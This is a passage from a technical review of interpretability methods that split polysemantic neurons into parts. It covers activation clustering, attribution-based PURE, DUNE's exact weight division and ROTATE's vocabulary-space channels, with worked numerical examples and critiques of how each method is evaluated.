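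Two of their numerical checks add little because the procedure itself makes the results likely. They found that distances between the apple and sports clusters are larger than distances within them, which is what a clustering algorithm is designed to produce. They also found that the images in a cluster have larger projections onto its concept vector than onto the neuron's own axis. But a group's average, scaled to length 1, always has the largest average projection for that group of any direction of that length.

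The 100 images are also less than 0.1% of the 130,000 in the collection, so the method can't find a meaning that appears only in weaker activations. O'Mahony and colleagues didn't try ablation or steering, so we don't know whether the network's output depends on either direction.

### Why concept vectors overlap

Two concept vectors from the same neuron usually overlap, even when the concepts are unrelated, because both are averages over inputs that excite that neuron. Suppose a layer has three neurons and we want to split neuron 1, which fires for apples and sports. Neuron 2 fires only for apples and neuron 3 only for sports. The average activation vectors for the two clusters could then be (5, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 4).

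We can measure the overlap between the two averages by cosine similarity, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Both averages have length √41, so their cosine similarity is 25/41, or about 0.61. The whole overlap comes from the two 5s, and both averages have a 5 because we selected images that excite neuron 1.

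A moderate projection onto a concept vector may mean only that the original neuron is active. For example, an apple image with activations (5, 4, 0) has a projection of 6.4 onto the apple vector, but also 3.9 onto the sports vector. A net-like image that excites only neuron 1, with activations (5, 0, 0), has a projection of 3.9 onto both vectors.

In a layer with 2,048 neurons, the selected neuron contributes a smaller share of the overlap, but background activity contributes more. If each of the other 2,047 neurons outputs 0.5 on a typical photograph, together they add about 512 to the squared length of every cluster average, while the selected neuron adds 25.

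Subtracting an average first reduces the problem, but the result depends on which average we subtract. If we subtract the average over all images, say (1, 1, 1), the two vectors become (4, 3, −1) and (4, −1, 3), with a cosine of 0.38. If we instead subtract the midpoint of the two clusters, (5, 2, 2), they become (0, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 2), which are exact opposites and lie on a single axis from sports to apples. O'Mahony and colleagues scale the cluster averages without subtracting anything, so the cosine between two of their vectors is weak evidence about whether the network treats the two concepts as related.

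### Grouping images by what made the neuron fire

An activation vector describes everything the layer detects in an image, including things that have no effect on the neuron we want to split. Dreyer and colleagues tried to leave these out. They assumed that each feature has its own circuit, a set of connected units that computes it, and that a polysemantic neuron is shared by several circuits. If so, the units that drive the neuron should differ between features.

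To find those units, they calculate an attribution for each unit i in the layer below neuron k:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the output of the lower unit, and the derivative ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ is how fast the neuron's output changes as that unit's output changes. For an active neuron that applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, the derivative is the weight on the connection, so the attribution is the unit's output times that weight, which is what the unit contributes to the sum.

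One example is a neuron that fires for both hairy dogs and mazes. Suppose it takes inputs from a hair detector with weight 2, a detector of maze-like lines with weight 1, and a sky detector with weight 0. A dog under a blue sky produces lower-layer outputs of (3, 0, 4), and a maze produces (0, 6, 0). Multiplying each output by its weight gives attributions of (6, 0, 0) for the dog and (0, 6, 0) for the maze. The neuron outputs 6 for both images, but completely different inputs cause it to fire, and the sky detector's output doesn't affect the attributions.

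Dreyer and colleagues calculate these attribution vectors for the 100 images that most excite a neuron and cluster the vectors with k-means, usually into two groups. The centre of each group represents a "virtual" neuron. They assign a new image to the group whose centre is nearest to the image's attribution vector.

The method doesn't change the network or the original neuron's output. It only adds a tag that records which virtual neuron was responsible. The tag has no magnitude, so it loses information when both causes are present. For example, an image containing a dog and a maze might have attributions of (6, 5, 0). It lies 5 from the dog centre and about 6.1 from the maze centre, so the method tags it as a dog, even though the maze supplied almost half of the neuron's output.

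In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) call the splits in both papers virtual and point out that tools such as steering can't act on them directly. The description fits PURE better, since a concept vector gives a graded reading for every input. The *DUNE* method, like the one in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), instead divides a neuron's incoming weights among new units.

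### When activations and causes disagree

Two images can excite a neuron for the same reason but have different activation vectors. Neuron 1028 in one of the networks that Dreyer and colleagues studied detects vegetation on the horizon. Some of the images that excite it also contain aeroplanes and others contain boats, which excite other neurons in the layer. If the layer had only three neurons, the activation vectors might be (3, 4, 0) with an aeroplane and (3, 0, 4) with a boat. Clustering by activation would tend to separate these images, even though their attributions for the vegetation neuron could be identical.

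The reverse happens when different lower units have the same effect on the whole layer. For example, one unit might detect dogs that face left and another dogs that face right, with both having the same weights to every neuron above. An output of 3 from either produces the same activation vector, but the attributions are (3, 0) and (0, 3), so PURE would split a neuron they excite into two. Because the activation vector is the same, though, later layers can't tell which way the dog faced unless a connection bypasses this layer. The neuron is better described as a dog detector that either unit can activate. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer could be a similar case.

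PURE can also miss a real mixture. If the only lower unit that drives our neuron responds to both lipstick and boars, the attributions are the same for both. Clustering by activation could still separate them if other neurons in the layer respond differently to the two. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the units in a circuit can themselves be polysemantic. They examine only one layer down and suggest clustering on whole circuits as future work.

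### How PURE compares with clustering by activation

Dreyer and colleagues tested neurons in the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers of increasing depth (ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). They cropped each image to the part that contributed to the neuron's activation and passed the crop to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A good split should produce groups of crops whose CLIP embeddings are close together within a group and far apart between groups.

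Attributions gave a better separation than activations in all three networks, with any number of clusters from two to five. In ResNet-101 with two clusters, PURE's separation came close to that of a reference method that clustered the crops directly using DINOv2, another image model. Distances between attribution vectors also matched CLIP's distances more closely than distances between activation vectors did.

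The comparison is fair in that both methods used k-means with the same number of clusters and differed only in the vectors they clustered. But it doesn't test the full procedure of O'Mahony and colleagues, who also discard outliers and small clusters. CLIP received only the crops, while the activation vectors described the whole images, so part of PURE's lead could come from ignoring the background. Clustering activations only at the position where the neuron fires might achieve some of the same benefit.

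A larger concern is that CLIP's distinctions may not match the model's. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs because they are different objects, but the neuron may be responding to the same feature in both. There is a similar dispute over whether 4e:55 detects cats and cars or a V shape. Dreyer and colleagues themselves ask whether the aim is to separate images by how they look or by what they mean to the model.

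Both methods fail on some neurons. Many of the top images for neuron 614 show lacewings, a type of insect, and many of those for neuron 1055 show buckeyes. For each neuron, these images are so similar that clustering by either activations or attributions puts them in one tight cluster and the remaining images in the other.

O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the neurons they examined, but Dreyer and colleagues think that most neurons in their three networks are rather monosemantic. They found that splitting brought a larger improvement for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50. The two studies used different networks and different criteria, and a distance threshold of 15 has no obvious counterpart in CLIP's distances.

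### What later work confirms and corrects

Bağcı and colleagues also compared the two kinds of grouping, in a DINOv2 model. They formed directions from clusters of activation vectors and subunits from clusters of contributions, which are closely related to PURE's attributions. The directions scored higher on one measure of coherence, but that measure uses the same activation space in which the clusters were formed. Three AI judges shown the top images preferred the subunits. A single label also predicted the subunits' activity much better than the directions' activity across a wide range of images, including those with weak activations.

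This comparison supports PURE's main claim on two of three measures, and the label test partly addresses the concern that only the strongest inputs matter. However, the two methods also turn their clusters into units in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping. A control that split the weights at random did substantially worse, so having more units doesn't explain the result.

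They also replaced k-means with an algorithm that infers the number of clusters from the data. With this algorithm, some neurons stay whole, and one of the examples splits into eight. But the number of clusters still depends on the minimum cluster size the user sets, and Bağcı and colleagues lower this setting when they want more subunits.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) changed images to see how ten neurons in ResNet-50 react, which neither of the early papers did. They used CLIP to cluster the 50 image patches that most excited each neuron, then replaced the most exciting patch in an image with another one. A patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation, while a patch from another of the neuron's clusters lowered it.

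This shows that the clusters affect the neuron differently. But if the neuron simply detected either of two things, a patch of the other kind should excite it too, since both kinds are among its top 50. The neuron may also respond to the surroundings, which don't match the new patch. The experiment also measures only the effect on the neuron, so it doesn't test whether later layers respond differently to the two clusters.

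Gupta and Kumar tried to check whether the patches form clearer clusters than chance would produce, but their baseline can't show this because they rotated all the CLIP vectors together. This leaves every distance between the vectors, and therefore the clusters, unchanged. Their ranking of neurons by polysemanticity also changed considerably with the number of patches, with a correlation of only about 0.42 between the rankings from 40 and 50 patches.

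*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a clustering approach for language models. The method produced three descriptions of one neuron in a Llama model: access to fields or attributes, programming keywords such as "Select", and function names with their parameters. All three concern computer code, and they could be three separate meanings or three varieties of one.

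## Can a neuron be split into parts that add up to it exactly?

Grouping the inputs that excite a neuron gives us labels or directions but doesn't change the neuron. Another approach is to divide its incoming weights among subunits whose weighted sums add up to the original one. If one subunit responded only to cats and another only to cars, they could replace the neuron without changing the network's output.

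### Splitting a channel with class labels

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues split channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 in this way. They first looked for channels relevant to more than one ImageNet class. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it has more than 3% of the layer's attribution for the class score in at least three quarters of the images.

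A channel relevant to two classes may simply detect a feature common to both, such as fur in two breeds of dog. To check, they averaged each lower channel's contribution over the images of each class, and treated the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages was below 0.5. Channel 1660, for example, is relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two lists have a similarity of 0.47.

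Suppose such a channel has weights of 4, 3 and 2 on three lower channels. The first contributes mainly for clocks, the third mainly for cauliflowers, and the second for both. The new clock channel has weights (4, 3, 0) and the new cauliflower channel has (0, 3, 2). Adding them would count the middle weight twice, so Hesse and colleagues include a residual channel with weights (0, 3, 0) and subtract it. If the lower channels output (1, 1, 0), the new channels output 7 and 3, the residual outputs 3, and 7 + 3 − 3 equals the original channel's output of 7.

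In this example, the cauliflower channel still outputs 3 for a clock. This leak was much smaller in the real network. For images of the first class, the new channel for that class averaged 114% of the original channel's activation, and the other new channel averaged −9%. For the second class, the averages were 125% and −21%. The residual was close to zero for both classes. These figures come only from new images of the two classes used to define the split, and only from those in which the original channel mattered.

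The method needs labels to determine which images to average together, so it can't separate two things that occur in the same class. It also divides a channel into only two concepts at a time. If the channel responds to something else as well, both new channels may keep the weights for it.

### How DUNE works without labels

Bağcı and colleagues replaced the labels with clustering in a method called DUNE ("disentangling units with no error"). For each neuron, they collect the inputs that excite it most. The main experiment used 400,000 image positions per neuron, compared with 100 images in the earlier clustering studies. For each input, they calculate a contribution vector by multiplying each lower unit's output by the neuron's weight on it, much as PURE does. The vector's entries add up to the neuron's weighted sum, apart from a constant called the bias.

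HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions separated by sparser ones, groups these vectors into clusters. Each cluster becomes a subunit, and the neuron's weights must be divided among the subunits.

For each lower unit, Bağcı and colleagues compare the sizes of its average contributions to the different clusters, ignoring their signs. A set of clusters S wins the weight if

ρ × (smallest contribution in S) > (largest contribution outside S)

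The margin ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.5 means that every winner must be more than twice as large as every loser. The winners split the weight equally, and the other subunits get none. If no set wins clearly, all the subunits get an equal share. The method tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most selectively to its own cluster. It divides the bias among the subunits in proportion to their average share of the weights.

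Take the weights (4, 3, 2) again. Suppose that there are two clusters with average contributions of (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 2), and that ρ is 0.5. Cluster 1 wins the first weight because 0.5 × 4 is more than 0. Cluster 2 wins the third because 0.5 × 2 is more than 0. Neither wins the second, because 0.5 × 3 is less than 3, so each gets half of it. The subunits' weights are (4, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5, 2). For lower-layer outputs of (1, 1, 0):

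- Subunit 1 outputs 4 + 1.5 = 5.5.
- Subunit 2 outputs 0 + 1.5 = 1.5.
- Together they give 7, the same as the original neuron's 4 + 3.

Dividing the shared weight among the parts, instead of copying it to each one, makes a residual unit unnecessary. The parts add up to the original neuron for every input because their weights add up to its weights. The network sums the parts before it applies an activation function, which avoids the mismatch that arises when each part goes through its own ReLU.

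Bağcı and colleagues argue that "virtual" splits don't directly allow feature visualisation (generating an image that excites a unit). This is true of PURE's tags but not of concept vectors, since O'Mahony and colleagues generated such images for both of neuron 35's vectors. A different advantage of DUNE subunits is that each accounts for a definite share of one neuron's output. Switching a subunit off subtracts that share and changes nothing else in the layer.

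### Any division of the weights is exact

The exact sum follows from arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the subunits are features. The weights (100, 1, −7) and (−96, 2, 9) also add up to (4, 3, 2). For the same input, they output 101 and −94, which also sum to 7.

The random splits that Bağcı and colleagues used as a control also reproduce the network perfectly, but they scored only 35.71 out of 100 for coherence, slightly less than the original units (36.2) and far less than DUNE's subunits (64.85). Principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variation, loses nothing if it keeps as many components as there are original dimensions, but it then scores only 23.38.

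Clustering the contributions therefore adds something beyond exactness. But random groups are a weak baseline because they combine unrelated lower units. A stricter control would divide a neuron's weights according to the clusters of a different neuron. If the resulting subunits were almost as coherent as those from its own clusters, DUNE would mostly be capturing the general structure of the lower layer.

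### Coherence against accuracy

The 64.85 comes from the main experiment, which used a medium-sized image transformer called DINOv2-B/14. DUNE and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the comparison all had an expansion factor of about 8, meaning roughly eight new units for each original one.

The coherence score is based on the 100 images that most excite a unit and the position in each where the unit is most active. It is the average cosine similarity between the model's activation vectors at those positions, with more weight given to stronger activations. The researchers also show three vision-language models the top nine images for each of two units from different methods and ask which set is more coherent. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons its units win by majority vote. To measure faithfulness, the researchers put each method's rebuilt activations back into the network. They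 report explained variance and a classifier's resulting accuracy on ImageNet classes.

| Units | Coherence | Win rate | Accuracy | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 42.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 66.9% | 84.29% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.92 | 57.0% | 82.86% | 90.28% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.59 | 27.3% | 84.27% | 99.97% |

Matching Pursuit had the most coherent units of any SAE, but it lowered accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. The JumpReLU SAE kept almost all the accuracy, but its units were less coherent than the originals. DUNE seems to avoid this tradeoff, with better coherence scores and no loss of accuracy beyond rounding.

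One method, a form of matrix factorisation called Semi-NMF, did better with the judges, winning 78.1% of its comparisons even though it rebuilds only about 57% of the variance. The first version of the paper, which used the name ELUDe for its own method, compared it only with SAEs and transcoders, a related kind of network, and the judges ranked it first on both image models. The November 2026 revision added Semi-NMF and PCA.

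It's unclear how much weight to give the judges' verdict. By CLIP similarity, the top 30 images for each Semi-NMF unit were less alike than those for each original unit (55.9 against 59.9). On the other main model, a vision transformer trained with labels, Semi-NMF won only 46.6% of its comparisons, while DUNE won 79.1%.

In that model, Semi-NMF reconstructed only 67% of the variance in the activations, but accuracy fell by just 0.2 percentage points, from 85.1% to 84.9%. Most of what Semi-NMF left out made little difference to classification, so an exact split would have improved accuracy very little.

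### A score in the model's own terms

Bağcı and colleagues compute the coherence score from activations in the same layer that DUNE splits, so that the score depends only on distinctions already present in the model. A score computed with an outside model such as CLIP might depend on distinctions that are absent from the model being studied, as with the windmills and dogs' ears.

The drawback is that it favors directions built from clusters in that same space, which scored 80.08. DUNE probably benefits in the same way, but less, because it clusters contributions from the layer below, and similar outputs there tend to produce similar activations in the layer above. When CLIP is used for scoring, DUNE still comes first, but the scores are closer together. DUNE scores 68.0, Matching Pursuit 65.5 and the original units 59.9.

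Another measure, SIM@1, tests whether a single concept predicts a unit's activity on new images, including images that activate it only weakly. One image-text model helps to choose the concept. A second estimates how strongly the concept is present in each new image, and the researchers correlate these estimates with the unit's activations. The average correlation was 0.34 for DUNE, 0.13 for random splits and 0.10 for the original units. DUNE is clearly better, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Unless the second model's estimates are poor, a typical subunit is far from detecting just one nameable thing.

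Results in other settings depend heavily on the measure. Each pair of numbers in this table shows the result for DUNE, then for the best of four SAEs, with SIM@1 as a percentage. The judges ranked six sets of units, including the originals.

| Setting | Coherence | SIM@1 | DUNE's rank with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger DINOv2 model | 65.9 / 61.4 | 30.2 / 37.2 | 3 |
| SigLIP2 | 68.0 / 55.7 | 24.0 / 22.8 | 2 |
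| ConvNeXt V2 | 32.7 / 30.4 | 18.5 / 33.0 | 4 |
| DINOv2-B/14, expansion factor 4 | 62.7 / 62.0 | 28.6 / 40.4 | 4 |
| DINOv2-B/14, expansion factor 16 | 66.8 / 55.4 | 36.2 / 30.2 | 1 |

DUNE has the highest coherence score in all five rows, but an SAE beats it on SIM@1 in three of them, and the judges ranked it first in only one. Outside these rows, they also ranked it first in two other layers of DINOv2-B/14 and in a smaller DINOv2 model. On ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, DUNE's SIM@1 of 18.5 is barely above the original units' 18.2. In the last row, DUNE produced only about 11 subunits per neuron, so it did better than the SAEs with fewer units.

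The same disagreement appears when Bağcı and colleagues change DUNE's minimum cluster size. Lowering it from 1,000 to 100 reduced coherence from 62.7 to 58.0 but raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 35.6, so the two measures would lead to different answers about how many parts a neuron has.

The margin ρ makes less difference. Coherence scores stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for any fixed ρ from 0.05 to 0.95, so choosing ρ separately for each neuron helps little. The score fell to 50.1 only when ρ was 1, which assigns each weight entirely to the largest contribution. Sharing the ambiguous weights therefore seems worthwhile.

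### What an unchanged network costs

DUNE preserves the network because it leaves nothing out, whereas most of the SAEs in the comparison rebuilt each activation vector from about 20 active latents. DUNE has roughly 6,000 subunits in the same layer, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that the subunits' outputs are dense and partly negative.

In the worked example, if only the shared lower unit is active, with outputs of (0, 1, 0), both subunits output 1.5, although neither receives any evidence of its own concept. Negative outputs can also cancel positive ones. Suppose a neuron has weights of 4 and −4 on two lower units, and each weight goes to a different subunit. When both lower units output 1, the subunits output 4 and −4, so both look active, but the neuron outputs 0 and passes nothing to the next layer.

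An SAE explains an activation vector approximately with a short list of latents, whereas DUNE explains it exactly but needs a list of thousands of numbers. Dropping the small numbers would shorten DUNE's list, but the remaining ones would no longer add up exactly to the vector, so the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy remains.

In transformers, Bağcı and colleagues split the outputs of an MLP layer's last step, which the model adds to the residual stream. DINOv2-B/14 has 768 of these outputs per layer, each a weighted sum of 3,072 neurons in the ordinary sense. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, these outputs have no special status, so there is little reason to expect any of them to have a single meaning. This makes them a weak baseline for judging the coherence of the parts. In one configuration, DUNE divided 673 of the 768 outputs, but this count doesn't measure how many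 of the 3,072 neurons are mixed.

Bağcı and colleagues also report that DUNE is the most stable method after PCA, which is deterministic and scores 100%. Repeated runs of DUNE produced subunits with an average similarity of 91.66%, compared with 86.85% for the most stable SAE. This comparison favors DUNE because the SAEs started from different random numbers, while DUNE has no random start and ran three times on identical data. The small differences between its runs come from numerical variation in the clustering software. The researchers also matched each subunit only with subunits of the same neuron, whereas an SAE latent could be matched with any other. The result shows that DUNE is repeatable on the same data, but different images might lead to different subunits.

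### Removing an object from a caption

*Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a stricter standard than an exact sum, requiring that raising or suppressing a feature change the matching behaviour. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a small model that describes images. They used 2,955 pairs of an image and an object the model had mentioned in its caption. For each pair, they asked the model whether the object was in the image and estimated how much each subunit in one layer of the image encoder contributed to a "yes". They then suppressed the contributing subunits and asked for a new caption.

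Setting all of these subunits to zero removed the target object from 69.1% of captions and kept 56.3% of the other objects. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of 38.9 out of 100. Zeroing the original units removed only 18.9% of the targets, and zeroing SAE latents removed 10–12%. The SAEs did much better when the researchers set latents to negative values instead. The best SAE then removed 52.9% of the targets and kept 60.4% of the other objects, for a combined score of 31.9. DUNE still leads, but by much less than the comparison at zero suggests.

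Some examples are quite precise. In one caption, a pizza became a flatbread, but the wooden board and toppings remained. In another, a train became a tractor of the same colours. On average, though, more than two in five of the other objects also disappeared, so the suppressed groups of subunits are not specific to their targets.

The experiment also shows that exactness is useful for editing a model. When activations passed through one type of SAE without anything being suppressed, the captions kept only 79.8% of the other objects. With DUNE they kept 97.1%, almost the same as with the original units (97.2%). Anyone editing a model through that SAE would have to separate the effect of the edit from the damage caused by the SAE itself.

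This is better evidence than coherent images, because it shows that later parts of the model depend on the subunits. However, the researchers chose subunits by their effect on the model's answer, so the test doesn't show that when a subunit looks like "dog" to people, the model uses it for dogs. The first version of the paper came closer to testing this by selecting subunits with automatic labels. Suppressing the ones labeled "dog" changed a caption about a dog in sunglasses on a motorcycle into one about a man. But that version gave only a few examples and didn't report how often the edit worked.

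### Language models and duplicates

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. The models' predictions stayed the same, but the subunits did less well than in image models. In one Gemma layer, descriptions written by a language model scored 75.9 at predicting which new passages activate a subunit, compared with 62.1 for the original units and 80.7 for the best alternatives. In another test, a model had to pick the odd passage out of five, where the other four activate the subunit. It was right 20.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

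These scores rise sharply when weak activations are not counted. By default, the description test counts any activation above 1% of a subunit's maximum. With a cutoff of 25%, DUNE scored 85.5, higher than any other method at that cutoff. With a cutoff of 75%, it scored 38.3% on finding the odd passage, compared with 42.6% for one of the SAEs. We would expect this if a subunit's strong outputs come mainly from its own weights and its weak outputs mainly from the weights it shares.

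A further test measured how well a description predicts the strength of a subunit's activity across new text. DUNE scored highest in that Gemma layer, with 8.3 against 7.0 for the best SAE, but it fell behind in another layer (8.1 against 10.1) and in Qwen (4.9 against 7.1).

The language examples also show that DUNE can find the same feature in more than one neuron. Neuron 139 in the Gemma layer splits into 24 subunits, one of which responds to text about biological processes. So does one of the 19 subunits of neuron 331. DUNE splits each neuron separately, so it doesn't identify the two as parts of the same feature. If text about biology changes hundreds of a layer's outputs, DUNE may produce hundreds of biology subunits, each holding one coordinate of what would be a single direction for the whole layer. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits that are strongly correlated with each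 other, but the sum then stays exact only if the remaining subunits can exactly reproduce the contributions of the deleted ones.

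## Can a neuron be split from its weights alone?

Clustering methods need many inputs, and the parts they find depend on which inputs the researcher chose. A neuron's weights are the same for every input. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which splits a language-model neuron using only its weights and the model's token vocabulary.

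ROTATE splits a neuron's weights into parts called vocabulary channels. Each channel is a direction in the residual stream, not a weighted sum of the MLP layer's neurons, so ROTATE splits a neuron in a different sense from concept vectors. It is closer to DUNE, which also divides a neuron's weights but uses inputs to decide how, while ROTATE uses vocabulary tokens.

### Weights as lists of tokens

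A neuron in a current language model has gate, up and output weights, each a vector with one entry per dimension of the residual stream. The neuron's activation is computed from the stream using the gate and up weights. The output weights are then multiplied by this activation and added to the stream.

The model compares the final residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. We can make the same comparison with a neuron's weights in place of the residual stream. The result, called the vocabulary projection, shows which tokens the output weights promote or suppress. The method goes back to the "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used it to study MLP layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions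 by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treating each layer's output as an update to the model's predictions. The projection is a less direct guide to the gate and up weights, because they detect patterns in the neuron's input and don't promote tokens themselves.

### Kurtosis as a sign of a single meaning

ROTATE looks for directions whose projections a few tokens dominate. It measures this by kurtosis, which for logits z with mean μ and standard deviation σ is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3. The fourth power gives extreme values most of the weight, and subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero. Here are three projections onto a vocabulary of ten tokens, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 3:

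| Projection | Logits | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One token dominates | 9 once, −1 nine times | 5.1 |
| Two tokens dominate | 6 twice, −1.5 eight times | 0.25 |
| No token dominates | 3 five times, −3 five times | −2 |

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether high kurtosis goes with a single meaning, using neurons that Hong and others had found to strongly promote one concept each in two language models. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because these neurons stand out for their clear vocabulary projections. But removing them also makes the models worse at producing facts about the concept, so the evidence linking them to it doesn't come only from the projections.

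Kurtosis also doesn't measure whether the dominant tokens are related. In the second row of the table, the kurtosis would be 0.25 whether the two tokens were "ride" and "riding" or "ride" and "Tuesday". A single token scores higher than a family of related ones. ROTATE probably finds families anyway because related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so a direction that raises "ride" also raises "riding".

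Other researchers measure the kurtosis of activations over many inputs, which is high when a neuron is usually inactive and occasionally very active. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reported high kurtosis for neurons that recur in separately trained models. *ICA Lens* (2026) found that directions with high kurtosis tend to respond to narrow patterns, such as a token or a short phrase. People and language models can easily spot these patterns in examples. The paper presents this only as a correlation. If it holds more widely, high kurtosis may indicate that a direction's meaning is easy to recognise, and a direction whose single meaning depends on a whole paragraph could have low kurtosis.

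### How ROTATE finds a channel

For each weight vector w, the algorithm repeats these steps 50 times:

1. Choose a random vector h and reflect w in the mirror at right angles to h, which gives a vector v of the same length.
2. Project v onto the vocabulary and calculate the loss, −λ × log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w).
3. Adjust h to lower the loss, for up to 3,000 steps. The final v is a channel.
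4. Find the tokens whose logits for v are unusually far from the mean, and set their logits to zero in all later searches.

The first part of the loss rewards a peaked projection, and the second penalises a channel for pointing away from the original weights.

Step 1 is a Householder reflection, which multiplies w by the matrix I − 2hhᵀ/|h|². For example, if w is (1, 0) and h is (1, −1), the result is (0, 1). The algorithm learns only the entries of h. With the right h, the reflection can point w in any direction, but it can't change w's length. This is why using two reflections, which together make a rotation, gave nearly identical results.

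Only the similarity term therefore ties a channel to its neuron. Moving from w to a direction at right angles to it raises the loss by 1. If λ is 0.3, a 28-fold increase in 1 + kurtosis makes up for this, since 0.3 × ln 28 ≈ 1. If λ is 0.1, it takes an increase of about 22,000-fold. The best configuration that the researchers found for each λ shows the tradeoff:

| λ | Share of w's length explained | Average overlap between channels |
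|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The middle configuration balanced the two best. Its channels leave a remainder 28% as long as w, so unlike DUNE's subunits, they don't add up exactly to the neuron.

The masking in step 4 is essential. Without it, 20 searches from different random starts kept finding nearly the same channel and explained only 0.19 of the length of w, compared with 0.78 with masking. Subtracting each channel from w before the next search, a common alternative, also worked less well than masking. The researchers mask some "glitch tokens" from the start because these tokens, which rarely appeared in training, have extreme vectors that would otherwise attract the search.

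ROTATE runs for 50 rounds even if a neuron has only one meaning, so the number of channels is not an estimate of how many meanings the neuron has.

### Examples of channels

ROTATE recovered both the positive and negative poles of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, without running the model. The neuron has positive activations on technical text about negation or polarity, such as comparison operators in code, and negative activations on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". One of its gate channels consists of forms of "negative" and another of forms of "until". Its output weights include a channel for "negative" and "positive", which the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Other output channels contain "wasn't" and "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and forms of "wait", which it promotes when its activation is negative.

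For a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the up weights gave channels for instructions, loyalty and control, and the output weights gave channels for following, orders and submission. As with clustering, the reader has to decide whether these are several meanings or aspects of a single one, obedience.

Reading the projection of w directly would miss most channels. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the neuron's own gate weights, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that a direct projection does not find.

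The same number is also a reason for doubt, because tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of about 128,000. Unless strongly promoted and strongly suppressed tokens balance out, the neuron's weights as a whole barely favour a typical channel token. The channels have some connection to the direct projection, since 2.9% of their tokens are in its top 200, compared with 0.08% expected by chance. But tests of the neuron's behaviour are needed to show whether the remaining tokens belong to the neuron.

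### Predicting what activates the neuron

The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and some text that activates it, so the descriptions depend on data even though ROTATE finds the channels without any.

To test whether a channel is faithful, the paper used a language model to write 40 sentences that fit the channel's description and 40 unrelated ones. The channel counts as faithful if the first set activates the neuron significantly more than the second (p < 0.05). This differs from the usual measure of faithfulness, which is how well the network works when a decomposition replaces the original activations.

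Completeness measures whether the channels cover the neuron's strongest activations. For a text that excites the neuron, the researchers selected the channel most aligned with the residual stream at that point. A judge model then had to pick that channel's description from five, four of which came from other neurons, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The baseline uses latents from existing SAEs that align with the neuron's gate weights. The researchers tried two ways of describing the latents, and the table gives the better result for each layer:

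| Layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE / SAE / random | Completeness: ROTATE / SAE / random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 / 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.44 / 0.20 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 / 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 / 0.34 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.42 / 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.49 / 0.20 |

Across both kinds of description, the SAE faithfulness scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.49, and ROTATE scored higher in every row. The faithfulness test is lenient, though. Descriptions with no connection to the neuron pass about a fifth of the time, while a threshold of p < 0.05 would suggest one in twenty. If we assume that wrong descriptions pass at the same rate as these unrelated ones, about 61% of the channels in Llama's layer 18 have correct descriptions, but only 30% of those in Gemma's layer 18 do. After the same correction for guessing, completeness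 scores of 0.49 to 0.60 correspond to 36–50% of the inputs.

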